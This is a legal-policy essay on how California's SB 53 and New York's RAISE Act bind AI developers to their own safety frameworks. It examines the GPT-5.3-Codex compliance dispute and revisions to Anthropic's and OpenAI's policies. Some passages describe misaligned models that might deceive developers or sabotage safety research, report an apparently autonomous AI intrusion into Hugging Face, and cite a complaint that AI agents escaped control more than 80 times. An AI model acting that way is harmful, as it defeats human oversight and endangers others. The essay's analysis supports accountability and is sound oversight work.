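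A developer that writes "we aim to have our models tested before release" makes a weak commitment, but it must still have that aim. If it booked a laboratory that withdrew two days before the release, it was still aiming to have the model tested. If it released four models in a row without setting aside any money or contacting a laboratory, the Attorney General could argue that it never had that aim.

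A company that promises to run a test "unless leadership decides otherwise" can skip it only if leadership decides to. If an engineer forgot to arrange the test, nobody made that decision, and the company broke its promise. The company might reply that its chief executive implicitly waived the test by approving the release, but that would be hard to accept if the executive did not know the test was missing. An executive who did know could waive it in a one-line email, for purely commercial reasons, without breaching the framework. A developer that wanted a narrower exception could require a written finding, made before release, that the model's risk was low. An investigator could then check whether the finding existed, when the executive signed it, and what it was based on.

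Real policies mix firm and loose wording. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its voluntary safety policy, states that before deployment, models with "High" capability in a dangerous area "must have" safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. But an appendix lets OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, make all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". Leadership can also act without the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews test results and recommends safeguards.

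If this policy were binding, OpenAI could argue that the appendix lets its chief executive waive any safeguard. The Attorney General could answer that the appendix only determines who applies the rules, and that "must" would mean nothing if the chief executive could waive them. The Attorney General's reading seems better, but it would not constrain OpenAI much, because leadership would still decide whether the safeguards were sufficient, and a court would probably be slow to overrule it on a technical question.

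Another exception in the same policy would be easier to enforce. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It may do this only if relaxing them does not meaningfully increase overall risk, it publicly acknowledges the change, and it stays more protective than the competitor. Outsiders could at least check whether OpenAI had publicly acknowledged the change.

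### Who settles an ambiguity

Under SB 53, the developer interprets its own framework first. The Attorney General may disagree with that interpretation, and a court decides if there is a lawsuit. SB 53 does not give any agency the authority to issue an official interpretation.

A court would have to choose how to interpret a framework, because it is neither a contract nor a statute. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which would help the state. But they also tend to interpret a law narrowly if it imposes penalties, so that people have fair notice of what is forbidden, and that would help the developer. The contract approach seems more suitable here, because fair notice matters most when someone else wrote the rule, and a developer writes its own framework and could have made it clearer. The published text is also meant for outsiders, so the developer's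 intention should count for little if no outside reader could have discovered it.

A developer might write its framework so that its own decisions about how the framework applies are final. The Preparedness Framework, for example, gives the Safety Advisory Group the "final determination" when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. A court could accept this as part of the rule and still ask whether the group actually considered the question before release. It would be harder for a court to accept a clause that let the company decide conclusively whether it had complied, because such a clause would eliminate the duty.

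The value of a clarification depends on whether the company publishes it before or after the release in question. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test "major releases", then releases a coding model on 1 March without testing it. On 10 March it explains that "major" refers only to general-purpose chatbots. A court could treat this explanation as evidence of what the company had meant, but the evidence would be self-serving, and nobody reading the framework on 1 March could have known about the explanation. If the company had published it in January, readers would have known the rule before the release, though the change might have triggered the separate duty to publish and justify a material modification.

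The duty to comply has no exception for trivial departures from the framework. Elsewhere in the same section, the Legislature limited duties to "material" modifications and "materially" false statements, but it did not similarly limit "comply with". Under a literal reading, a company that promises an internal report within ten working days and finishes it on the eleventh has violated the law. A court might avoid that result by accepting substantial compliance, meaning that the company fully achieved the promise's purpose. The Attorney General could also decline to sue, and because the penalty depends on severity, such a case would hardly be worth bringing.

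An honest mistake is not a defence to noncompliance either. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies only to the subdivision that bans false statements, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described it the same way. A summary by McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, could wrongly suggest that the same defences apply to all noncompliance, because it describes the penalties as covering "noncompliance, including for false and misleading statements". If a company reasonably misreads its framework, skips a required test and announces that it has complied, the exception protects the announcement but does not excuse the skipped test.

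### Promises beyond catastrophic risk

A framework can include promises about dangers that SB 53 does not cover. OpenAI's statutory framework, for instance, covers the manipulation of public opinion because it also serves as a summary of the company's safety framework under the EU's code of practice. A company could promise in such a document to monitor daily for election influence campaigns, then stop for a month.

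The Attorney General could point out that the law requires compliance with the framework and that the company designated the whole document as its framework. The company could reply that the law defines a framework as protocols for catastrophic risks, so the passage on elections is not part of it despite being in the same file. The definition strengthens the company's argument, but it would not excuse breaking a commitment that serves other purposes as well as reducing catastrophic risk. For example, a commitment to log access to model weights would be binding even if the company had adopted it mainly to protect trade secrets, because logging also helps prevent catastrophic misuse.

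### Why a developer might keep two documents

A developer can limit its legal exposure by keeping ambitious promises out of its statutory framework. Anthropic, for example, has a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate statutory Frontier Compliance Framework. If Anthropic skipped an external review that only the policy required, it would break a public commitment but not its legal duty to follow its framework. If the framework also required the review, or promised to follow the policy, skipping the review could lead to a penalty. The ban on misleading statements would still apply if Anthropic claimed that the review had taken place.

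There are also less self-interested reasons for separating the two. OpenAI explains that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law and does not depend on legal thresholds for computation. The Preparedness Framework focuses on severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An incident that killed 300 people would far exceed California's threshold of 50 but fall well below OpenAI's. The policy notes that OpenAI's safeguards also address many less severe harms, but its formal thresholds were not designed for them. A statutory framework has to cover the risks between the two thresholds.

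OpenAI's statutory framework may not be fully separate from its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI writes in the statutory framework that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it governs deployment. The Attorney General could argue that this makes the appendix part of the statutory framework, especially since the law requires a description of internal governance and the statutory framework's passage on it is short. OpenAI could reply that referring readers to more information is not a promise to follow it. The Attorney General has a reasonable case for the appendix, but a much weaker one for the rest of the Preparedness Framework. Winning on the appendix would also achieve little, because the appendix gives OpenAI's leadership the final say.

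### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation that a company had broken its framework came five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work through long tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the accompanying safety report, treats the model as the company's first with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the cut-off on all three of the company's main hacking tests.

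Nolan (2026) reported the accusation on 10 February in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without misalignment safeguards that its own framework required at the High level. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and might deceive its developer, sabotage safety research or hide what it can do.

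The accusation treated the Preparedness Framework as the document that SB 53 made binding. OpenAI's reported reply in February did not dispute this, and OpenAI did not publish its separate statutory framework until 28 May. It would have gained little by arguing that the Preparedness Framework was not the binding document, because the law had required a published framework since 1 January and OpenAI would have had to identify another.

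#### The disputed wording

The dispute turned on a table in the Preparedness Framework. For each dangerous capability, the table describes the threshold, the risk that comes with it, and the safeguards. The safeguards for High cybersecurity capability include the following requirement:

> "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment"

The entry adds that this is for "large-scale internal deployment" but does not mention how independently the model can act. OpenAI does address this in the neighbouring column, which explains the risk. It warns there that models able to bypass its technical controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine its handling of every other risk. Long-range autonomy is OpenAI's term for the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

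OpenAI said in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The spokesperson said that the model had completed the full testing and governance process and had not shown long-range autonomy on indirect tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that judgement.

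The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

Most of the published commentary sided with the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* and said he had seen no credible argument that OpenAI had complied. He also reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had investigated and found the company's explanations unconvincing. These are the views of advocates and critics, and no court has ruled on them.

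In April 2025, before anyone had a stake in the dispute, Zach Stein-Perlman summarised the new policy in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* as requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment at the High cybersecurity level. His summary supports the Midas Project's interpretation, but he qualified it with "probably", which supports OpenAI's claim that the text was unclear.

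#### Which reading is better

OpenAI's best evidence is the explanation of the risk, which links it to autonomy. A separate table in the Preparedness Framework also lists long-range autonomy as a capability still under study. It requires a report on misalignment safeguards for models that are High in any tracked area, and defers further deployment decisions until the category "matures". This suggests that OpenAI's drafters connected misalignment safeguards with autonomy throughout.

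Two features of the text support the opposite reading. First, the requirement is already limited to large-scale internal deployment. The drafters could have added autonomy as another condition in the same entry, but did not. Second, an appendix lists several ways for OpenAI to show that its protection against misalignment is sufficient, including tests of long-range autonomy showing that the model cannot act autonomously. That option would be hard to explain if a model without autonomy needed no such safeguards. The Midas Project's reading is therefore better, although the text is less clear than Calvin and Mowshowitz suggest.

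The choice of reading also determines whether the lack of a good test for autonomy hurts OpenAI or the state. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model completes by typing commands. If every High model needed the safeguards, OpenAI could not reliably use a lack of autonomy to show that it had met the standard. If only autonomous models needed them, the state would have to prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous, and the lack of a good test would help OpenAI.

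The evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy is suggestive but not conclusive. The model scored 77.3% on TerminalBench, according to Mowshowitz, compared with 64% for its predecessor. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that it was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. Neither result shows that the model could plan and carry out a whole attack without human direction.

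Mowshowitz also argued that OpenAI was inconsistent because it treated the model as High in cybersecurity when it could not rule that out, but did not treat the model as autonomous for the same reason. This is a good criticism of OpenAI for not being cautious enough, but a weaker argument that it broke the law. The Preparedness Framework calls for a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a threshold and does not state a general rule that doubt counts as crossing it.

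#### What the state would still have to show

Even if a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI would have several defences:

- **The model may not have been High.** OpenAI only "treated" it as High as a precaution. The state could answer that OpenAI described this treatment as "activating the associated safeguards", and did not say that it meant only some of them.
- **Internal use may not have been "large-scale".** The policy does not define the term. OpenAI's monitoring system covered all internal use of its Codex coding tools through standard software, and staff used early versions of the model to debug its own training. This suggests extensive use, but OpenAI gave no figures.
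- **Other safeguards may have been enough.** The appendix lets OpenAI rely on one or more kinds of protection, including restricted permissions and evidence that the model behaves as intended. OpenAI believed that its monitoring showed a low tendency towards misalignment. However, it also conceded that this monitoring checked actions only afterwards and would not be adequate for the formal report on internal deployment risks.
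- **The model may not have been a frontier model.** GPT-4.5 was the only OpenAI model in CSIS's May 2026 count of models above the computation threshold. If GPT-5.3-Codex fell below it, breaking the Preparedness Framework might not have violated SB 53. OpenAI did not raise this defence in the reply that Nolan reported.

OpenAI's clarification would probably not help it much. It appeared with the public release, but the disputed safeguards concerned internal use, which had begun earlier. The clarification could be evidence of what OpenAI had meant, but outsiders could not have learned the rule from it during that earlier use. The adherence duty was not yet in force before 1 January 2026, so conduct before that date could not have breached it.

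The dispute has not been publicly resolved. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. Six months later it was still preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

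The disputed requirement may since have lost its legal force. OpenAI's statutory framework of May 2026 describes a middle tier of cybersecurity capability in nearly the same words as the High threshold, but does not attach the misalignment requirement to it. Instead, OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations. Mowshowitz had worried that the law was punishing OpenAI for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them, which gives every developer a reason to make weaker or vaguer commitments.

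### The argument over the Critical threshold

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face led to a similar argument about the next higher threshold. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quoted Calvin as saying that the model involved looked "awfully like" it had met the Preparedness Framework's criteria for Critical cybersecurity capability. The founder of the Midas Project also thought a plain reading supported this.

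Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. In one of the framework's firmest promises, OpenAI says it will "halt further development" of such a model until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

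By July, however, OpenAI had named a different document as its framework under SB 53. That document repeats the description of Critical capability almost word for word as its highest cybersecurity tier, but omits the promise to halt. It allows OpenAI to approve continued development if the company judges the remaining risk acceptable. If the critics were right about the model and OpenAI kept developing it, the company would have broken the Preparedness Framework, but not necessarily the law. The Attorney General would have to show that OpenAI had continued without properly judging the risk acceptable, or that its SB 53 framework had incorporated the earlier promise to halt.

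In August, OpenAI cited the Critical cybersecurity threshold to explain why it had temporarily slowed the scaling of its models. It had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while staff strengthened the research environments. eWeek reported that it had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. These pauses were narrower than a halt to development, so they would satisfy the older promise to halt only if that promise had not yet taken effect or OpenAI had already specified the required safeguards. The second condition would be fairly easy to meet, because the promise requires OpenAI only to specify the safeguards before resuming development, not to put them in place. A separate passage requires sufficient safeguards during the development of a Critical model, but lets OpenAI judge what is sufficient.

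## Annual review and notice of changes

A framework binds a large frontier developer only until the developer changes it, and both states allow changes at any time. Under section 22757.12(b) of California's SB 53, in AGORA's copy, the developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it must clearly and conspicuously publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. Section 1421(2) of New York's RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's text, has the same rules and applies from 1 January 2027.

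Neither state requires developers to give advance notice of a framework change, get approval for it, or provide evidence that the new version is as safe as the old one. The lack of an advance notice requirement looks deliberate, because the next subdivision requires a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" a model's deployment.

### The annual review

A review doesn't have to lead to changes, and the developer doesn't have to publish its findings or even disclose that the review took place. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a developer reviewed its framework and changed nothing or never reviewed it at all. The law also doesn't define "year". A company could review its framework in January 2026 and again in December 2027, almost 23 months later, and still have reviewed it once in each calendar year.

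OpenAI removes this doubt in its statutory framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, by promising an assessment at least once every 12 months from the date SB 53 took effect. The first is therefore due by 1 January 2027. OpenAI also lists what its lawyers will consider, including new model capabilities and incidents at other companies. If OpenAI missed the deadline, it would breach its own framework even if a court read "year" loosely.

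The words "as appropriate" give the developer a lot of discretion, but they don't make updating optional in every case. Suppose a developer relies on a biology test to tell whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and its review finds that every new model now gets full marks. If the developer left the test in place, the Attorney General could argue that an update was plainly appropriate. But proving what the review had found would be difficult, since the law doesn't require a written record of it.

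### Which version applies before publication

During the 30-day period, a company's rules can differ from its published framework. Suppose a company's framework requires an outside laboratory to test every frontier model before release. On 1 March the board approves a new version without that requirement. On 10 March the company releases a model that no outside laboratory has tested. It publishes the new version and its reasons for the change on 31 March, the last day allowed.

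The Attorney General would argue that the old text still applied on 10 March. Subdivision (a) requires a developer to write, implement, comply with and publish one framework, so it must comply with the version on its website. Anyone who read that version on 10 March would have seen that outside testing was compulsory. If unpublished changes took effect, a company could break a rule and claim afterwards that it had already repealed it.

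The company would answer that, under the law, a modification exists before it is published. Under subdivision (b), a developer that "makes a material modification" then has 30 days to publish "the modified" framework. If a change took effect only on publication, the 30 days would serve little purpose, and the company would have to keep following a rule that its board had dropped.

The company's reading fits the wording of subdivision (b) better, so the new text probably applied. But the company would need to prove that it had made the change by 10 March. The law defines a framework as "documented" protocols, so a dated and approved text would count. An executive's unrecorded decision to skip the test would be a breach, because it would not have changed the framework.

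The framework's own rules on amendment could change the answer. Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to publishing each new version on or before the day it takes effect. If the framework had included that clause, the version published on 31 March could not have applied on 10 March, and the release would have been a breach.

The public might notice the change before 31 March. The transparency report for the new model has to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, so readers could compare that summary with the promise still on the website. But if the company only used the model internally, it would not have to publish a transparency report, and outsiders would probably not learn of the change until the new framework appeared.

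The company should still have to publish the change if the board restored the testing requirement on 20 March, though this case is harder. The company might argue that it had nothing to publish because its website was accurate again. But it made a material modification on 1 March, and the law has no exception for modifications that a developer later reverses. Such an exception would let a developer suspend any safeguard for three weeks around a release and never tell anyone.

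It is also unclear whether the 30 days begin when a change is approved or when it takes effect. If a board approves a change on 1 February that takes effect on 1 March, publication would be due in early March counting from approval, or on 31 March counting from the effective date. The later date seems more natural, because the company is still following the old rules until 1 March.

### What makes a modification material

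Neither law defines "material". In its ordinary legal sense, the word would probably cover any change to a framework that could affect how a regulator, customer or outside expert judges the company's handling of catastrophic risk. A one-word change from "must" to "may" in a rule on safeguards would qualify, but correcting a spelling mistake would not.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its voluntary Preparedness Framework would clearly have counted as a material modification. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model presenting more than "medium" risk. After the revision, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

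The duty covers changes that strengthen a framework as well as those that weaken it, because the law refers to modifications without distinguishing between the two. A developer that doubles its testing must therefore still publish and justify the change.

Companies may be tempted to call a change a clarification. Anthropic did so in April 2026, when it revised the threshold at which it considers AI research to be automated. The earlier wording could have meant that AI had doubled either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic (2026) chose the rate of progress and wrote that the update did not significantly change the policy's substance. But Anthropic also notes in the policy that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress, so it had chosen the reading that its models would probably reach later. A change like this to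 a statutory framework could well be material, even if the company called it a clarification.

Several small edits might also add up to a material one. For example, a company might review any model that answers 140 of 200 laboratory questions correctly, then raise that threshold by five every month for eight months. Each increase is minor, but the threshold ends at 180, and some models that would once have needed review no longer do. The law refers to "a material modification" and has no rule for adding changes together. The best approach would be to compare the current text with the last version that the company justified, since a developer could otherwise avoid explaining a large change by dividing it into small ones. The company could fairly object that it wouldn't know which edit will make the total change material, but it could solve that problem by giving a short reason for every edit.

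### Challenging a justification

A developer that publishes a new text without a justification plainly violates the law. A poor justification is much harder to challenge, because the law requires "a justification" but not a sufficient one, and no agency has to accept it.

Suppose a company drops outside testing and explains, "The tests delayed each release by two weeks, and our competitors do not use them." This probably complies because it gives a reason for the change, though many readers would find it alarming. "We have updated our framework to reflect our current approach" is more doubtful because it restates that the text has changed without explaining why. The Attorney General could argue that it is not a justification.

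A company that gives a false reason for changing its framework could violate the ban on misleading statements. This could happen if it wrote that outside tests had found nothing useful when its internal records showed that they had found serious flaws. A state can therefore challenge a justification that is missing or dishonest, and perhaps one that has no substance, but probably not one that is unwise.

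The redaction rules also apply to the justification for a change, so a company that replaced one security control with another could withhold details that would help a thief.

Publication must be "clear and conspicuous". In 2025, before the law applied, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had changed an early promise about its next safety level. Anthropic's version history page did not explicitly highlight the change, though a marked-up PDF linked from the page discussed it. Such a link would probably not meet SB 53's standard for publishing the justification for a material modification.

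### Anthropic's changes in 2026

Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy five times between February and July 2026. The 30-day rule did not apply to these changes, because Anthropic's framework for SB 53 is a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. But the policy's changelog is detailed enough to show what a company changes and how it explains the changes.

| Version | Stricter | Looser | Published reason |
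|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 24 February | Detailed risk reports and public safety goals | No general promise to hold back a model that lacks adequate safeguards | One company's restraint may not make the world safer if others continue |
| 3.1, 2 April | None | Arguably, the threshold for automated AI research | Readers found the wording unclear |
| 3.2, 29 April | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review of risk reports and approve the reviewers | None | None in the changelog |
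| 3.3, 26 May | Unclear | Unclear | A revised weapons threshold would "better track the threat model of concern" |
| 3.4, 8 July | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a public risk report | A narrower research threshold, and fewer staff who see unredacted reports | The threshold was hard to define, and some information was too sensitive to share widely |

Version 3.0 made the largest change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In the new version, Anthropic separates what it will do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to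 following the recommendations on its own.

Anthropic's reason is that catastrophic risk depends on all developers. If one paused while the others carried on, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic kept some conditional promises. For instance, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay development or deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

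This would count as a justification under almost any standard, because it identifies the promise that changed and explains why. Anthropic (2026) published a separate post on its thinking the same day. The entry for version 3.2 is more doubtful, since it describes the trust's new powers but not why Anthropic granted them. SB 53 requires a justification for any material change, including one that strengthens oversight.

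Versions 3.1 and 3.4 also show how small edits can accumulate. In April, Anthropic settled on the rate of progress as the basis for the threshold. In July, it added that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if AI tools were making that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might well continue without accelerating. The argument is coherent, but the two edits, made about three months apart, together made the threshold harder to reach.

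The entries for versions 3.0 to 3.3 on Anthropic's web page carry the same dates as the versions themselves, so Anthropic would have met a 30-day deadline. The page does not cover the Frontier Compliance Framework, so it does not show whether that document has changed since Anthropic published it in December 2025.

SB 53's notice rule covers only commitments in a developer's statutory framework. Anthropic wrote more broadly at the time that the law ensures developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later, Anthropic openly gave up its general promise to hold back unsafe models, but the notice rule would not have stopped it from doing so quietly.

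### OpenAI's changes after May

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. If the Preparedness Framework had been its statutory framework until then, as the Midas Project assumed in February, replacing it was a material modification. The new document omits the promise to halt development of a model with Critical cybersecurity capability and the disputed requirement for misalignment safeguards.

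OpenAI's announcement said that the new document applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific regulatory obligations. That explains why the document exists, but not why it omits those two promises. OpenAI could reply that it dropped neither promise, because the Preparedness Framework remained in use. This is a fair answer about its practice, but a weaker one about its legal duties, which may have become lighter that day.

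The next changes followed the intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, described stricter rules for the company's research. OpenAI now required stronger isolation for programs that run code written by a model, and monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to its more capable models. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computation (the computation used to run a model) that it covers.

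Every change OpenAI described tightened its rules, and it gave two reasons: the intrusion and early evidence that its Astra model might have Critical cybersecurity capability. On 7 August, OpenAI began to require monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. If that was a material modification of its statutory framework, OpenAI had until 6 September to publish the modified text. Its 18 August post came before that deadline and gave reasons, but it was not a modified framework, and the only framework it mentioned was the Preparedness Framework.

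OpenAI could argue that it had not modified its statutory framework. A company is free to do more than its framework requires, and the existing text already covered monitoring and isolation in general terms. If every new internal rule counted as a modification, companies would have to publish a revised framework every few weeks. But OpenAI also promised to keep the framework "up to date with" its policies and procedures under SB 53. Mandatory monitoring of its most dangerous model looks like such a procedure, so OpenAI probably needed to add it at some point, though it did not commit to a deadline.

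OpenAI was slower to change its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting it. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* found that Astra had met the Critical threshold and linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no revised version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post rather than a new framework, which described how the company uses isolation and monitoring from training to deployment.

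A company can end a practice that it has described only in a blog post without notifying anyone under subdivision (b). According to eWeek, the bigger test would be whether OpenAI turned its emergency safeguards into permanent requirements. OpenAI has also asked California to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI could make its new monitoring rules binding on itself without new legislation by adding them to its statutory framework. SB 53 would then require it to follow them for as long as they stayed there.

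### Google, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta both updated their frameworks in April 2026. Google's rules became stricter, with tracked levels and higher recommended security, but the Future of Life Institute criticized both companies for weakening or dropping promises to pause. xAI's framework became fuller as legal deadlines approached.

To tell whether a company met the deadline, an outsider needs to know both when it adopted a change and when it published it. The month of an update is not enough, and usually only the company knows the adoption date. A company that adopted a change in January and published it in April could date the document April, and readers would have no reason to suspect a delay.

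### The case for free revision

Companies learn from using their frameworks that some rules are mistakes. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and found four areas where it had fallen short of the letter of its rules. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late because staff were improving the methods. Anthropic believed the delay had produced better tests, so it extended the testing interval from three months to six. It had also required a safety margin that its testing methods could not reliably measure. A company that could not correct such rules would have to choose between breaking them and doing worse work.

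Developers may also need to act quickly. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI immediately paused some research that let models run code or use the internet. If the law required 30 days' notice before any material change, a developer might hesitate to write an urgent safeguard into its framework.

The objection is that a promise means little if the person who made it can rewrite it at will. A developer whose framework would delay a profitable release can follow the framework, break it, or change it. SB 53 penalises only the second choice. Anthropic's 2024 review is useful evidence for this side as well, because in two of the four areas the company responded partly by relaxing or reconsidering the rule it had missed. (Under SB 53, a new rule would not excuse an earlier breach.)

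Publishing reasons does put some pressure on a company, because customers, employees and legislators can see what it has given up, and critics can quote its explanation. But Anthropic's reason for version 3.0 suggests that this may not be enough. A company that expects to fall behind less careful rivals may accept the criticism and weaken its promise anyway. Anthropic concluded that the best solution was probably for third parties to decide whether each developer's safety arguments were adequate, but neither state requires this.

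The argument from speed is much stronger for changes that improve safeguards than for changes that weaken them. A law could let developers strengthen a safeguard immediately but require 30 days' notice before they weaken one. Revisions that do both would be hard to classify. Version 3.0, for instance, added risk reports but removed a promise to hold back unsafe models. The rule could apply to each safeguard separately, so the risk reports would have started immediately and the promise would have lasted another month. Developers would sometimes have to keep a useless rule for 30 days, but that seems a small burden if it lets outsiders object before a safeguard disappears.

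A developer could also go further than the law by committing in its framework to give 60 days' public notice before weakening any safeguard, including the notice rule itself. The duty to comply with the framework should make that commitment enforceable, so a company that dropped a safeguard without the promised notice would be in breach even if it published the new text on time. OpenAI's statutory framework has no such rule. Under it, OpenAI sends material updates to a board committee "for oversight" and promises to publish the reasons within 30 days, which SB 53 already requires.

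## Reports on compliance and the ban on misleading statements

SB 53 gives outsiders no right to inspect a developer, so Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Outsiders also have the company's own reports and statements, which California's section 22757.12 regulates (AGORA's copy). New York's section 1421 has nearly identical rules on public reports, misleading statements and redactions (New York State Senate's text).

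### The transparency report

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions.

A company could cover all seven in half a page without mentioning catastrophic risk. A reader may not learn whether a laboratory with $300 million in revenue tested if its model could help with nerve agents.

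A large frontier developer must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework for that model. The summary of those other steps is the most useful for checking compliance. If a framework requires a safety committee to review each model and the report doesn't mention a review, readers have a reason to ask whether it happened.

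The omission wouldn't prove a breach, because a summary can leave out minor steps and the law doesn't expressly require the developer to list steps it skipped. The law also doesn't require a developer to update a report when it learns something new about a model after release.

Under paragraph (c)(3), a system card that contains the required information counts as the transparency report. This avoids duplication, but the developer doesn't have to label the four summaries, so readers may have to search a very long document for them. The requirement to publish "clearly and conspicuously" still sets some limit, and a company that mentioned its outside evaluators only in a footnote on page 190 might not comply.

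The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers to make similar disclosures directly to regulators, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. California's approach lets anyone read the report, but companies have more reason to leave sensitive detail out of a public document.

### Confidential summaries of internal use

Subdivision (d) covers a company's internal use of its models, including unreleased models, which need no transparency report. A large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets by telling Cal OES in writing. A two-year interval would be hard to defend as reasonable, since a company might train and retire several models in that time. New York gives the state more control over the timing.

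Because of the word "any", subdivision (d) requires a developer to summarise the assessments it has made but doesn't require it to make one. A duty to make one has to come from the framework. A company that promised in its framework to assess internal use only for models above a high danger threshold could go a year with nothing to send.

The public does not see the internal-use summaries. Cal OES must limit access to personnel with "a specific need to know", and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The Legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From 2027, Cal OES must also send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised information about critical safety incidents, but the report need not include anything from the summaries.

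It is less clear whether the Attorney General, who alone can sue for a penalty, may read the summaries. The law expressly lets Cal OES pass incident reports to other state agencies but has no such provision for the summaries. The Attorney General's staff could argue that enforcing the law gives them a need to know, and the text doesn't limit "personnel" to people who work for Cal OES. That argument seems right, though Cal OES might be cautious about acting on it.

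Developers can publish more than the law requires. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August under the company's voluntary policy, covers unreleased models and includes an appendix on how Anthropic monitors internal use.

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, according to San Jose Inside's *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI did not have to mention those events in a transparency report unless it was deploying the models involved, and most would have been reportable as incidents only if they had injured someone.

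The state had obtained some information through its investigative powers. It served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, as the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, even a regulator with a subpoena can struggle to find out what happened inside a developer.

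### What the ban covers

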